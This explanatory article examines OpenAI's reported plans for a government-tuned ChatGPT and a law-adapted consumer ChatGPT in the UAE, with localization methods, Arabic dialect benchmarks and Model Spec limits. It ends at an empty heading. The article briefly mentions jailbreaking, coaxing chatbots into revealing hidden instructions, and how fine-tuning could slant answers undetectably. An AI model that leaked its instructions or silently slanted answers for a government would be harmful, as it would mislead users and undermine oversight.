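# Regional versions of ChatGPT: the UAE arrangement as a model for other countries

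## The two versions of ChatGPT reported for the UAE

In early 2026, a news report described two plans by the American company OpenAI to change its chatbot, ChatGPT, for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). OpenAI was working with an Abu Dhabi company, G42, on a special version for the UAE's government. Separately, it planned to adapt the ordinary ChatGPT to Emirati law. The two plans are easy to confuse, but they concern different users and different changes. Other governments also want AI that fits their own language and law, and they may ask for something similar.

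ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and computes, piece by piece, what text is likely to follow. The model's weights are the many billions of numbers that determine those computations. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model does well on a vast body of text. Inference means running the finished model to answer a request. A developer can adapt a product to a country by changing the weights, by giving the same model different instructions, or by running an unchanged model on computers inside the country. Any of these might be called a "local" ChatGPT, but only changing the weights produces a different model.

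### What Semafor reported

The news site Semafor broke the story on 6 February 2026 in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). OpenAI officials told Semafor that the company was designing a fine-tuned version of ChatGPT for the UAE government. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples, which costs far less than building a new one. This is the firmest claim in the article because it came from OpenAI itself, but it covers only the customer and the method, not how the chatbot would answer political questions.

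Albergotti cited unnamed "people familiar with the matter", who described a product that would accommodate the local language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The finished version was also expected to be fluent in the local Arabic dialect, and it "may come with content restrictions". The parties were still working out the details.

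The claim about dialect is more credible than the claim about the political line. Dialect is an uncontroversial aim, and OpenAI has commercial reasons to pursue it anyway. The claim about the political line comes from one anonymous person, who said the UAE hoped for it. That person worked on the project and was well placed to hear what the UAE wanted, but the report contains no confirmation from OpenAI that it had agreed. The stage of the work is also unclear: the headline says OpenAI is "in talks" with G42, while the first sentence says the two companies have already started building.

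The rest of the plan concerned the global consumer version of ChatGPT, which anyone can use. According to Albergotti, OpenAI would keep offering it in the UAE, where it would work much as it does elsewhere except when Emirati law prohibits certain content. In those cases, OpenAI planned to adapt ChatGPT to the law and tell users when content triggered a restriction. Albergotti did not say when this would happen, list the prohibited subjects or give an example of an answer that OpenAI had already changed.

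Albergotti suggested that if a country were to prohibit the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, a user there who asked about gay rights might get a message saying that the request violates that country's law. This was the report's only example, and it was the reporter's own hypothetical about an unspecified country in the future, so it is not evidence of how ChatGPT answers that question in the UAE. Such qualifications tend to get lost in retelling. *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products*, a short summary in The Decoder, says that the global ChatGPT will be adapted to local laws and will notify users, although OpenAI had only expressed an intention to do this.

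### The two products side by side

| | Government version | Consumer ChatGPT in the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | The UAE's government | The general public |
| Who adapts it | OpenAI, with G42 | OpenAI |
| What changes | Fluency in the local dialect; possibly content restrictions; possibly a political line consistent with the monarchy's | Content that Emirati law prohibits; otherwise the product works as it does elsewhere |
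| What the user is told | The report mentions no notices | A message when content triggers a legal restriction |
| Stage in February 2026 | In development, or still under discussion | A plan |
| Authority for the claim | OpenAI officials for the government use; unnamed people for the political line | Semafor's account of OpenAI's plans |

The message to users is a real difference between the products. A user who is told that the law blocks part of an answer knows there is something to look for elsewhere. A model fine-tuned towards a government's outlook would answer without any sign of which parts of the text were slanted.

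How much that would matter depends on who would read the chatbot's answers, which the report leaves unclear. "Use by the government" could mean civil servants drafting memos, but it could also include a public service through which residents deal with the state. The wish to "project" a political line makes more sense if the chatbot has an audience outside the ministries, but Albergotti does not say whether members of the public would use this version.

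### OpenAI, G42 and the Emirati state

OpenAI had been offering governments something like this for nine months. On 7 May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries (OpenAI, 2025), a programme within Stargate, its data-centre venture with Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI promised to help partner countries build data centres within their borders, to keep developing security controls for its models and to raise a national start-up fund with each partner. It also promised to "provide customized ChatGPT to citizens", adapted to their language and culture, to improve healthcare, education and public services. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate. OpenAI planned ten projects for the first phase, and the UAE was the first partner. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the data-centre agreement, which includes G42.

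In 2025, OpenAI promised a customized ChatGPT for citizens. In Semafor's 2026 report, however, company officials described the Emirati version as a tool for the government. Neither text describes this tool as fulfilling the 2025 promise. On the day Semafor published, OpenAI added a line to its launch post linking to the principles that guide its localization of ChatGPT, so the company had a written position ready when the story appeared.

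That launch post also makes the anonymous remark about the monarchy more significant. OpenAI presented the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it says includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control. A chatbot that repeated a ruling family's political line would be hard to reconcile with that aim, but the only evidence that anyone intended one is a single unnamed person's account.

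G42, which calls itself the leading technology holding group based in the UAE, had already announced a partnership to bring OpenAI's models to finance, energy, healthcare and public services in the region. The Decoder dates the partnership with OpenAI to October 2023, so the work on a tuned ChatGPT grew out of a relationship more than two years old.

G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. He leads the country's biggest sovereign wealth fund, as Albergotti notes. He is also Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairs the emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, according to a release from Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2025). Another company he chairs, the investment firm MGX, co-led a $122 billion funding round for OpenAI, according to Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs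 MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026).

In Abu Dhabi, the man who heads G42 is also a very senior state official, so an instruction from the company about what the model should say would be difficult to tell apart from a government instruction. In many countries, a company that tuned a chatbot for the government would be more independent of it.

### From February to the November agreements

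Four days after the Semafor story, the Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced a partnership with Inception, a G42 subsidiary, to put AI into the Abu Dhabi government's back offices. The first tools, for procurement and hiring, included "virtual purchasing assistants" for repetitive orders and a system that matches Emirati job seekers to posts. The department was aiming for what it calls an "AI-native government" by 2027 and said more than 100 uses of AI were already in operation. The announcement does not mention OpenAI or ChatGPT. Abu Dhabi was evidently buying a good deal of AI from G42's companies regardless of what happened to the tuned chatbot.

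In mid-2026, Inception changed its name to Inception42. Campaign Middle East's *G42’s Inception rebrands to Inception42* describes a shift from a research institute to a company that deploys AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, inside governments and large firms. In July, Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s Inception42 installs AI agents across UAE government* (2026) reported that the company planned to start deploying these agents across the federal government that quarter, with the goal of automating half of government operations within two years.

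Inception42 has also worked on Arabic without OpenAI. It developed Jais 3 with Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) presents Jais 3 as a tool built to master Arabic dialects, and the Jais platform can transcribe the dialects of 19 Arab countries. The UAE therefore does not depend on a tuned ChatGPT for all of its Arabic AI, although transcribing speech is a narrower task than answering questions in dialect.

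OpenAI began running its models in the UAE that summer. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reported that eligible businesses, public bodies and schools could now have their requests processed on chips inside the country. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* limits the guarantee to the chips that run the model, so routing, logins and some other processing may still happen abroad. The model offered at launch was GPT-5.2, one of OpenAI's standard models, and running it in the UAE required no change to its weights.

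OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then came to Abu Dhabi, and on 2 November 2026 OpenAI and Emirati organizations signed four agreements in the presence of the crown prince. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), which carries the text of the state news agency, lists them all:

- ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, will use OpenAI's technology across its operations, with inference inside the UAE. Stanciuc (2026), in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*, describes a multi-year deal for OpenAI Frontier, a product for deploying AI agents.
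- Mubadala, a sovereign investor, will apply AI to investment analysis and risk assessment, with Inception42 as a partner.
- The Abu Dhabi government and OpenAI launched a project called Machine-Readable Government.
- Inception42 and OpenAI agreed to work together for five years to spread the use of OpenAI's models in government, business and education across the UAE. OpenAI supplies models and engineers, and Inception42 contributes its own applied AI and consulting services.

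Machine-Readable Government is the part that most directly affects the state's work. The project converts written regulations into rules that software can process. An AI system then checks an application against those rules and returns an assessment that cites the relevant clause, and an official makes the final decision. The first pilot does this for food imports at the Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, confirms that the pilot is in operation and that its computing takes place in Emirati data centres.

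CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026) gives the fullest description of the project, which would put rules from different departments into one format. Planned uses include construction permits, business licences and procurement. Routine approvals that used to take days could take minutes. The shared format may also help officials spot where rules overlap or conflict, and test a proposed rule before it takes effect. The government keeps ownership of the data, which is not used to train AI models. The project's designers do not intend the system to decide on its own in high-stakes matters, or in cases that materially affect a person's rights, eligibility or access to essential services.

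How far the project has spread is less clear. Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) describes the AI-native government as a goal and reports only one pilot. CairoScene mentions "use cases currently active across 40 government entities", but it also calls the food-import scheme the first pilot. The figure of 40 probably refers to the emirate's wider AI programme, which had more than 100 uses in operation in February.

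The pilot is a kind of local adaptation, but very different from the one Semafor described. The model checks applications against Emirati rules supplied to it. An importer or an official can look up the cited clause and dispute the result, whereas a political outlook trained into a model's weights would have no clause to consult.

### What became of the government version

As of early December 2026, ten months after the Semafor report, no published account said whether OpenAI and G42 had released the tuned government version, renamed it, included it in the November agreements or dropped it. The state news agency's text on the November agreements does not mention a tuned ChatGPT.

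It is reasonable to guess that the tuned chatbot was absorbed into the five-year agreement. Both involve the same companies, and the agreement covers government use throughout the UAE, so it is broad enough to include such a product. The timing also fits, since a senior Abu Dhabi official said that the partnership with OpenAI "began early this year" (Essaid, 2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*), and Semafor's story dates from the same months. But the official did not connect the partnership to the tuned chatbot. The clients also differ, as Semafor wrote of the country's government, while the food-import project belongs to the emirate of Abu Dhabi, which has its own administration.

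The silence is weak evidence for any of the other outcomes. A state news agency has good reason to advertise faster permits and little reason to advertise restrictions on what a chatbot may say, and a tool for officials could be introduced without a press release. The UAE may also have lost interest. Since the summer its public bodies have been able to run OpenAI's standard models on chips inside the country, and a standard model may be all they need for checking import papers or analysing investments.

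## How one model is adapted to one country

OpenAI has not disclosed how it would tune ChatGPT for the UAE. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets out principles for localization, which means changing an AI product to fit a country's language, law, institutions or norms, but names no training technique. The usual methods are well known, however. They differ in cost, in how quickly a developer can undo them and in whether anyone outside the company could detect them.

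### Where a developer can intervene

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the software puts it into a longer text, which usually begins with the operator's instructions and may include passages from documents. The model computes an answer from all of this text, using weights the developer set beforehand. A separate program may then check the answer. A developer can change the answer at any of these steps.

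Fine-tuning and preference training are forms of post-training, the further training of a finished base model, and both change the model's weights. For fine-tuning, the developer collects example conversations, each pairing a request with the desired answer. Software then adjusts the weights slightly to make each desired answer more probable. After thousands of adjustments, the model answers new requests in a similar way. Fine-tuning suits habits that are easier to show than to describe, such as a dialect or the style of an official letter. It could also give the model a political outlook, if the examples consistently expressed one.

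In preference training, the model produces two answers to the same request, a person picks the better one, and training makes answers like it more likely. This method suits questions of judgement, such as how blunt a criticism should be, but the results depend heavily on who picks the answers. If ministry staff regularly chose the gentler of two assessments, the model would become gentler about ministries, even if nobody had written a rule requiring it.

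A system message is a set of written instructions that the operator places before the user's words, usually hidden from the user. It does not change the model's weights. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, reserves system messages for OpenAI and ranks them above instructions from users and outside developers. OpenAI can use them to vary the rules by product or by characteristics of the user, such as age, so varying the rules by country would be a small step. System messages work well for explicit rules, such as replying in Emirati Arabic, but they cannot supply a skill that the model lacks.

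With retrieval, the software searches a chosen collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input. This suits local facts that change often, such as fees and regulations. Abu Dhabi's food-import pilot uses a similar approach. Under the Model Spec, retrieved text has no authority by default, so the model should ignore instructions hidden in a document. The document's facts can still affect the answer, and whoever selects the collection decides which facts are available.

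A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that classifies requests or finished answers as allowed or prohibited. It can block an answer or replace it with a standard message. Language models are somewhat unpredictable, as Albergotti notes, and users can "jailbreak" them to get around their restrictions, so a filter gives the developer a second check, although it will block some harmless text and miss some prohibited text. It cannot improve the model's Arabic, and it is too crude to give answers a consistent political slant.

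| Method | Main cost | How fast the developer can reverse it | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Good examples, computing time and new safety tests, with much of the work repeated for each new base model | At once, by returning to the untuned weights; removing a single habit takes another round of training | Little from one answer; perhaps a pattern across many, compared with the standard model |
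| Preference training | People to compare answers, plus computing time and tests | As for fine-tuning | Even less, because each answer can be accurate while the emphasis shifts |
| System message | Writing and testing the text, plus slightly more computing per request | Minutes | Usually nothing directly, though users sometimes coax a chatbot into repeating its instructions |
| Retrieval | Building the collection and keeping it current | As soon as someone adds or removes a document | Cited documents are easy to check; missing ones are not |
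| Filter | Labelled examples, plus an extra check on each message | Minutes to switch off; longer to retrain | A refusal is obvious; a silent deletion is not |

OpenAI plans to restrict illegal content in consumer ChatGPT and tell the user. A system message or a filter fits this plan best because both can be edited quickly when laws change. A filter can also trigger a notice when it blocks text, whereas a slant in the model's weights produces no distinct event that could trigger one.

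### Why OpenAI does not retrain the model

The government version, by contrast, involves fine-tuning. Albergotti reports that OpenAI "adds new layers" through post-training rather than retraining its models for local markets, which would be "cost-prohibitive". Retraining would mean repeating pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, for every country.

The reporter's phrase "adds new layers" may be imprecise. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies lists of numbers by large grids of weights called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the existing weights and adds no layers. Some methods add a small set of new weights, called an adapter, that works alongside the original ones. The best-known of these methods is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, and its arithmetic shows why tuning can take so little computing power.

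Take a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It holds 16,777,216 weights, and full fine-tuning may adjust every one of them. With LoRA, the developer freezes W and trains two thin matrices instead: A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Each holds 65,536 weights, so the adapter adds 131,072 in total, or 0.8% of the original number. The adapted model then uses

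W′ = W + BA

Multiplying B by A produces a 4,096-by-4,096 grid, the same size as W, so the software can add the two number by number. A condenses the 4,096 numbers that reach the matrix into 16, and B turns those 16 into corrections to all 4,096 outputs. The number 16 is the adapter's rank. A low rank limits the corrections to a few patterns. This is often enough to change a model's style but is less suited to teaching it many new facts.

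Every training example still has to pass through the whole model, so the cost of training falls by less than 99%. Most of the saving is in memory, because the software tracks adjustments only to the small matrices. Adapters also take up little storage and are easy to swap. A company could run one base model with a different adapter for each customer, and removing an adapter would restore the original model exactly. The main expense of adding another country would then be local examples and testing.

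Researchers have already used LoRA to adapt a model to a neighbouring dialect. *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM* (2025) describes tuning ALLaM, an Arabic model from Saudi Arabia, on a private set of Saudi instructions and answers. A separate program that classifies written dialects rated the tuned model's output as closer to Saudi or Gulf Arabic than that of strong open models. LoRA would fit Semafor's description of OpenAI's work, but so would other methods.

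### How well untuned models handle Gulf Arabic

Whether the UAE needs a tuned model depends partly on how good the standard models are in Arabic. Arabic speakers use Modern Standard Arabic for news, official documents and schooling, and regional dialects for most conversation. *Mizan* (2026), a study of Iraqi Arabic, reports that the main Arabic leaderboards test only Modern Standard Arabic and that scores on them have reached their ceiling, so they are little help in judging the standard models.

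The most relevant evidence on Emirati Arabic comes from *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026). Its dataset contains 3,471 short dialogues about daily life in 13 Arab countries, 283 of them from the UAE, each in both standard Arabic and the local dialect. Native speakers revised and translated the dialogues. In the first test, a model had to choose the culturally appropriate reply from three options. MBZUAI's *AI can spot the right answer at an Emirati wedding* (2026) describes one dialogue in which a man carries an incense burner among wedding guests to perfume them as an honour. In the wrong options, he is disinfecting the hall or staging a folk performance.

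Across the 13 countries, OpenAI's GPT-5 chose correctly 94.8% of the time in dialect and 94.3% in standard Arabic. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same. The strongest models in the study therefore read dialect about as well as standard Arabic.

The ability to write dialect is harder to measure. GPT-5's translations from standard Arabic into Emirati scored 4.48 out of 5, but GPT-5 also did the scoring. Averaged over all the dialects, it gave its own translations 4.53 and native speakers' translations 3.86, which is a reason to distrust its ratings. The researchers compared those ratings with human ones on a sample of Emirati translations. For GPT-5's output, the two differed by an average of 0.04 points on whether the meaning was preserved, but by 0.76 points on fluency. The 4.48 is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 preserves meaning, but weak evidence that its translations sound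 Emirati.

In another test, GPT-5 had to continue dialogues in Emirati, and an automatic dialect identifier matched its output to the UAE 0% of the time. Al Kautsar and colleagues attribute this largely to the identifier, whose labels do not match national borders and which often classed Emirati replies as Najdi, a Saudi dialect. When any Gulf dialect counted as correct, GPT-5 succeeded in 61% of the dialogues from Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Yemen. It can often write recognizable Gulf Arabic, but nobody has shown that it can reliably write Emirati.

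Smaller models do much worse on harder material. For *DialectalArabicMMLU* (2025), Altakrori, Habash and colleagues had people translate 3,135 academic and professional questions into five dialects, then tested 19 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. With four options per question, the models averaged 49.8% in Emirati, 51.9% in standard Arabic and 62.8% in English. The drop from English to standard Arabic was about five times the drop from standard Arabic to Emirati. An Emirati official who wants reliable analysis might therefore gain more from a model with better Arabic in general than from one with better Emirati.

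These studies are also evidence of how much a system message can achieve. When Altakrori and colleagues named the dialect in the prompt, accuracy in Emirati fell by 2.3 points. In the study of daily-life dialogues, naming the country and region usually helped. Fanar-1-9B, a small Arabic model, rose from 35.0% to 53.4% in dialect, although GPT-5 stayed at 94.8%. The results probably differ because the country matters to a question about wedding customs but not to one about algebra. Telling a model that its user is Emirati should help when the answer depends on local customs, and it may slightly hurt elsewhere.

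The most recent test covers Saudi dialect. For *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 31 prompts that require local knowledge, such as a thank-you that literally means "may God whiten your face". Human scorers awarded points for each correct element and deducted points for errors, so a score could fall below zero. Kimi K3 averaged 53.1%, GPT-5.6 52.6%, Gemini 3.7 50.7% and Claude Opus 5 42.7%. GPT-5.6's scores varied widely, from −44.8% to 88.9%.

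Those averages are low partly because the researchers, who work at the company Perle, rewrote or dropped any prompt that a model answered perfectly in a trial. The types of error are more informative. Only 11% of errors involved invented facts, while 37% involved misleading framing or the wrong register, such as a formal answer where a Saudi speaker would be casual. A user who does not know the dialect would probably miss errors in framing or register.

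### What dialect tuning can add

An unnamed person at OpenAI told Albergotti that the company can tune a model for a local dialect with subtle tweaks that make better use of language samples already in the pre-training data. That data includes some Gulf Arabic, but far more of the written Arabic available to developers is in the standard language, so a model's replies tend to drift towards it. Tuning makes the dialect's words and grammar more likely in the right settings. A fairly small set of examples can do this because the model has already learned some of the dialect.

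The research partly supports this account. One of the researchers behind the daily-life dialogues told The National (*UAE's MBZUAI leads project to help AI understand Arab culture*, 2026) that models already contain the cultural knowledge and sometimes need only a little guidance to use it. *Alyah* (Alkaabi, Alzubaidi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,173 multiple-choice questions collected from native Emirati speakers. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 47.9%, and the version its developer fine-tuned to follow instructions scored 74.6%. Some of that gain may reflect greater skill at answering questions rather than better Emirati. Fine-tuning also doesn't always raise the score. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 40.8% to 25.7%, about what guessing would achieve.

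Specializing a model in Arabic can help further. On the same test, the general Falcon-H1-7B scored 65.1%, while its Arabic-specialized counterpart scored 82.2%. Both models come from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which also built the test.

The approach is limited in the UAE because the training data holds few samples of Emirati, which, as Alkaabi and colleagues point out, people mostly speak and rarely write. When Al Kautsar and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, on dialect dialogues, the share of its Moroccan replies that the identifier recognized as Moroccan, a dialect with a very distinctive vocabulary, rose from 18% to 56%. For dialogues from the Gulf group, the share recognized as Gulf Arabic fell from 27% to 20%. OpenAI could get better results because its models are far larger and start from a much higher level, but it would probably need new Emirati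 text or recordings as well as tweaks.

A home-grown model is not always the best starting point for a government. Gaber, Allam and colleagues (2026) adapted several open models to five Arabic dialects in *MBZUAI at AMIYA Shared Task 2026*. Their best model for Saudi dialect was built on Aya, from the Canadian company Cohere, while the Saudi-made ALLaM gave the best results for Egyptian. Even a model built for Arabic may not reply in dialect. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (2025) reports that a larger ALLaM interpreted dialect reliably but tended to reply in standard Arabic or a formal hybrid.

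### One question through both products

The following example of how the methods could combine is invented, and there is no public evidence that either product behaves this way. Suppose someone asks, in Emirati Arabic, whether a government programme to move citizens into private-sector jobs has worked.

Consumer ChatGPT in the UAE would presumably use the same weights as everywhere else. The model might search the web, find official employment figures and a critical study, and use both in its answer. If Emirati law prohibited one passage of that answer, such as an accusation against a named official, a system message could instruct the model to leave it out, or a filter could remove it from the finished text. Under OpenAI's plan, the user would then see a legal notice. The rest of the answer, including the material from the critical study, should stay the same.

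The government version can be adapted in more ways. Fine-tuning on Emirati conversations would make its replies sound local. If many of the examples came from ministry briefings, the model might also learn to open with achievements, as the briefings do. If officials rated its answers during preference training, it could learn to replace "the programme missed its target" with "the programme continues to make progress". A system message might tell the model to treat official statistics as definitive. If the model retrieved its sources from a collection of government reports, it would miss critical studies that weren't in the collection, and a filter could remove any mention of a programme's opponents. OpenAI's own rules limit some of these changes, but they are stricter for consumer ChatGPT than for versions for institutions.

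Every sentence in such an answer could be true. To detect the slant, a tester would have to ask both products the same question many times, because the wording varies between attempts, and count how often each one mentioned the missed target. Anyone in the UAE with access to consumer ChatGPT could test that version, but people outside the government may not have access to the government version.

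## OpenAI's position: local changes within fixed limits

OpenAI published its case for localization on 6 February 2026, the same day as the Semafor report. In the post, OpenAI names one project, a pilot for students in Estonia, and says it is exploring pilots with other countries, but it does not name the UAE. The post sets out a general policy, so readers also need the Model Spec to work out what it means for the two Emirati products.

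### The case for adapting a shared model

Only a few countries can build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. The rest can go without, settle for a weaker model of their own or use a foreign one that knows little about their laws and customs. OpenAI says governments regularly ask it for more than translation and want "sovereign AI they can build with us". Sovereign AI is AI that a state can host, direct or shape to a degree it considers sufficient. OpenAI proposes to keep one global model, adapt it to each country's language, laws and cultural norms, and publish limits on these changes that apply everywhere.

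The argument depends on those limits, because without them adaptation could mean whatever a government asked for. Under the limits, people in a small country get a much better model than their country could build, along with some guarantees that their government did not write. Publishing the limits also helps outsiders check them, since someone who finds a slanted answer can point to the rule it breaks. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) argues that a public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a fault or a deliberate choice.

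OpenAI also argues against imposing its own values, because if its models obeyed only the instructions it considered good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone. OpenAI makes this point about users and developers, but it applies to countries too, since an American company has a weak claim to decide how a chatbot should discuss family life in Abu Dhabi. The argument is less persuasive when a government and a user want different things, because deferring to the government then means overruling the user.

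The best argument for adapting consumer ChatGPT to local law is that it preserves access. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) presents obeying local law as a way to make AI available to all of humanity. A company that refuses to follow a country's content laws may have to leave, and residents would then lose the entire product rather than a few passages. How much residents benefit from compliance depends on how much content the law requires the company to remove.

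OpenAI compares AI to electricity, as infrastructure that every country needs. This argument is weaker. It supports giving everyone access to AI but not changing what they receive, since a power station supplies the same current to a ministry and to the ministry's critics.

### Who can override which rule

OpenAI assigns an authority level to almost every rule in the Model Spec, and to the instructions that people give the model. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. The levels, from highest to lowest, are:

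| Level | Who can override a rule at this level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, including OpenAI in a system message | Do not help to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups |
| System | OpenAI, in a system message | Obey applicable law, and tell users what the law has removed |
| Developer | OpenAI or a developer | Give legal and medical information without definitive professional advice |
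| User | OpenAI, a developer or a user, with an explicit instruction | Be objective; do not lie |
| Guideline | Any of them, even implicitly through context | Do not avoid a topic because it is controversial |

A developer here is a customer that builds its own product on OpenAI's models. G42 or an Emirati ministry could be one.

Before September 2025, the highest rules had the same rank as OpenAI's system messages, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Since then, root rules have formed a separate top level above system messages. OpenAI can still write a system message for a particular country, but the model should ignore any part that conflicts with a root rule. OpenAI can change root rules only by rewriting the Model Spec.

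Objectivity and honesty rank much lower. In its March explanation, OpenAI calls them defaults, meaning that others can change them. Because it also regards them as a basis for trust, it allows only explicit instructions to override them, so that a vague hint does not lead a model to depart from the facts. OpenAI argues that requiring explicit instructions keeps any change transparent.

The instruction is transparent to whoever gives it, but someone else may be reading the answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user then asks whether the model believes in affirmative action. Under the Model Spec, the model should say no and argue against it. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may be unaware of the instruction, and says it generally gives developers this freedom.

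### Limits for all products and limits for consumer products

Authority levels tell the model whose instructions to follow. The red-line principles are promises by OpenAI about how it will let anyone use or adapt its models, and some of them apply to every deployment, including both Emirati products:

- Nobody may use the models for severe harms, which OpenAI defines to include persecution, mass surveillance, torture, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction.
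- Nobody may use them for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", to undermine human autonomy or to erode participation in civic processes.
- OpenAI will safeguard people's privacy when they use AI.

A ministry that used the government version to compile files on residents who criticized it would break several of these promises, even if local law allowed the practice.

OpenAI makes further promises only for products that it offers directly to consumers, such as ordinary ChatGPT:

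- People should have easy access to reliable information that matters for their safety.
- OpenAI will be open about the important rules behind its models' behaviour, including significant changes it makes because of local law.
- Customization, personalization and localization should never override a principle above guideline level, except for legal compliance.

Of these, the limit on localization matters most for ordinary users in the UAE. Objectivity is a user-level rule, which a developer can normally switch off, but a government's wish for friendlier coverage is not a sufficient reason to switch it off in consumer ChatGPT. OpenAI adds that the model must not let third parties introduce biases or omissions in consumer ChatGPT that could undermine people's ability to form informed opinions. A government asking for changes to OpenAI's own product would be such a third party.

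Under the objectivity rule, the model should answer factual questions from reliable evidence. On most moral questions, it should describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. However, it should clearly condemn fundamental human rights violations such as slavery. When people disagree, it should give the strongest arguments for each view.

The rule leaves some room for culture. OpenAI illustrates it with a question about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. A good answer explains why communities value jirgas and mentions that some of their rulings have drawn criticism on human rights grounds, but doesn't say that modern courts should replace them. An answer about an Emirati institution could be similarly respectful while still mentioning criticism of it.

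Under this rule, the model should give each view attention in proportion to its evidence and its "level of acceptance", but OpenAI does not specify whether that means acceptance in the user's country or worldwide. A view that is marginal in the UAE may be common elsewhere. In February, OpenAI wrote that localization may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". That would prevent local opinion from changing the facts in an answer, but it is less clear whether it would stop the model from giving locally popular views more space.

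The principle that no topic is off limits has less protection because it is only a guideline, which the consumer limit on localization does not cover. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about Tiananmen Square, and the model should describe the 1989 protests and massacre rather than refuse or talk about the square as a symbol of national unity. Considered alone, the principle's status as a guideline suggests that a localized ChatGPT could decline such questions.

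Other rules narrow that gap. The objectivity rule protects significant views, which a refusal could leave out. OpenAI also writes, in a separate root-level section, that the model should never refuse a request unless the rules or a valid instruction require it. So a polite refusal to discuss a lawful but awkward subject would be hard to justify in consumer ChatGPT, even though the guideline ranks low.

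OpenAI's extra promises for consumer products apply to the government version only if OpenAI offers that version directly to the public. OpenAI encourages developers and the administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow these promises but does not require it, because they may not make sense in every case. For example, a company's customer-service bot does not need to discuss the company's competitors fairly. OpenAI adds that users can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience.

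That reassurance matters in the UAE because OpenAI planned to keep consumer ChatGPT available there. A resident who doubted a government chatbot's answer could ask ChatGPT the same question. This would help only residents who suspected a problem, and only if the law did not require the same material to be removed from both products.

Whether OpenAI's consumer promises apply could therefore depend more on who provides the chatbot than on who uses it. They would apply if OpenAI offered the customized ChatGPT that it promised citizens in 2025. But if a government offered a similar chatbot to the same citizens through its own portal, OpenAI would only encourage the government to follow those promises.

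### The exception for local law

The limit on localization is much weaker where the law is involved. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI adds in brackets "except as it relates to legal compliance". The corresponding sentence in the February post has no such exception and, read alone, is a promise that people in every country will get the same facts.

The February post as a whole does not support that reading, because OpenAI goes on to explain how it will tell users about content it omits due to legal requirements. In March, OpenAI again described its commitment without the exception, writing that it would never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. The most consistent interpretation is that the exception still applies and the later summaries leave it out.

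OpenAI could defend both statements by treating cultural adaptation and legal removal as separate processes. Adapting the language and tone would not change the facts. Removing illegal content would change the answer, but the user would know. This position is coherent, but the user still gets fewer facts. If the law requires OpenAI to remove criticism of a policy but not praise, the answer is one-sided even with a notice that something is missing.

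OpenAI sets conditions for such changes. In each affected response, the model must say what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. It must also identify anything it adds because of the law, such as a government-required statement. Finally, it must preserve users' ability to form informed opinions, which may be impossible when the prohibited material is the main evidence on one side of an argument.

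The size of the exception depends on each country's laws. OpenAI refers to "applicable legal constraints" but gives no test for separating a published law from an official's private request, or a narrow law from a sweeping one. The same rule would cover a ban on publishing people's bank details, which would remove little from political answers, and a ban on criticizing a country's rulers, which could remove most of an answer about how they govern.

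OpenAI treats legal compliance as a system-level rule, so it ranks below the root rules, and it is also subject to the red-line principles. If a law required ChatGPT to help identify members of a persecuted group, the model should refuse. It should also continue to provide safety-critical information where the red-line principles require it.

A root rule also prohibits the model from treating law enforcement as a goal of its own, so it should not report someone for asking a forbidden question. OpenAI does monitor use of its products automatically. After human review, it may refer cases to the police if they involve an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. A question about a banned political subject would not normally qualify.

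### What the government version could do

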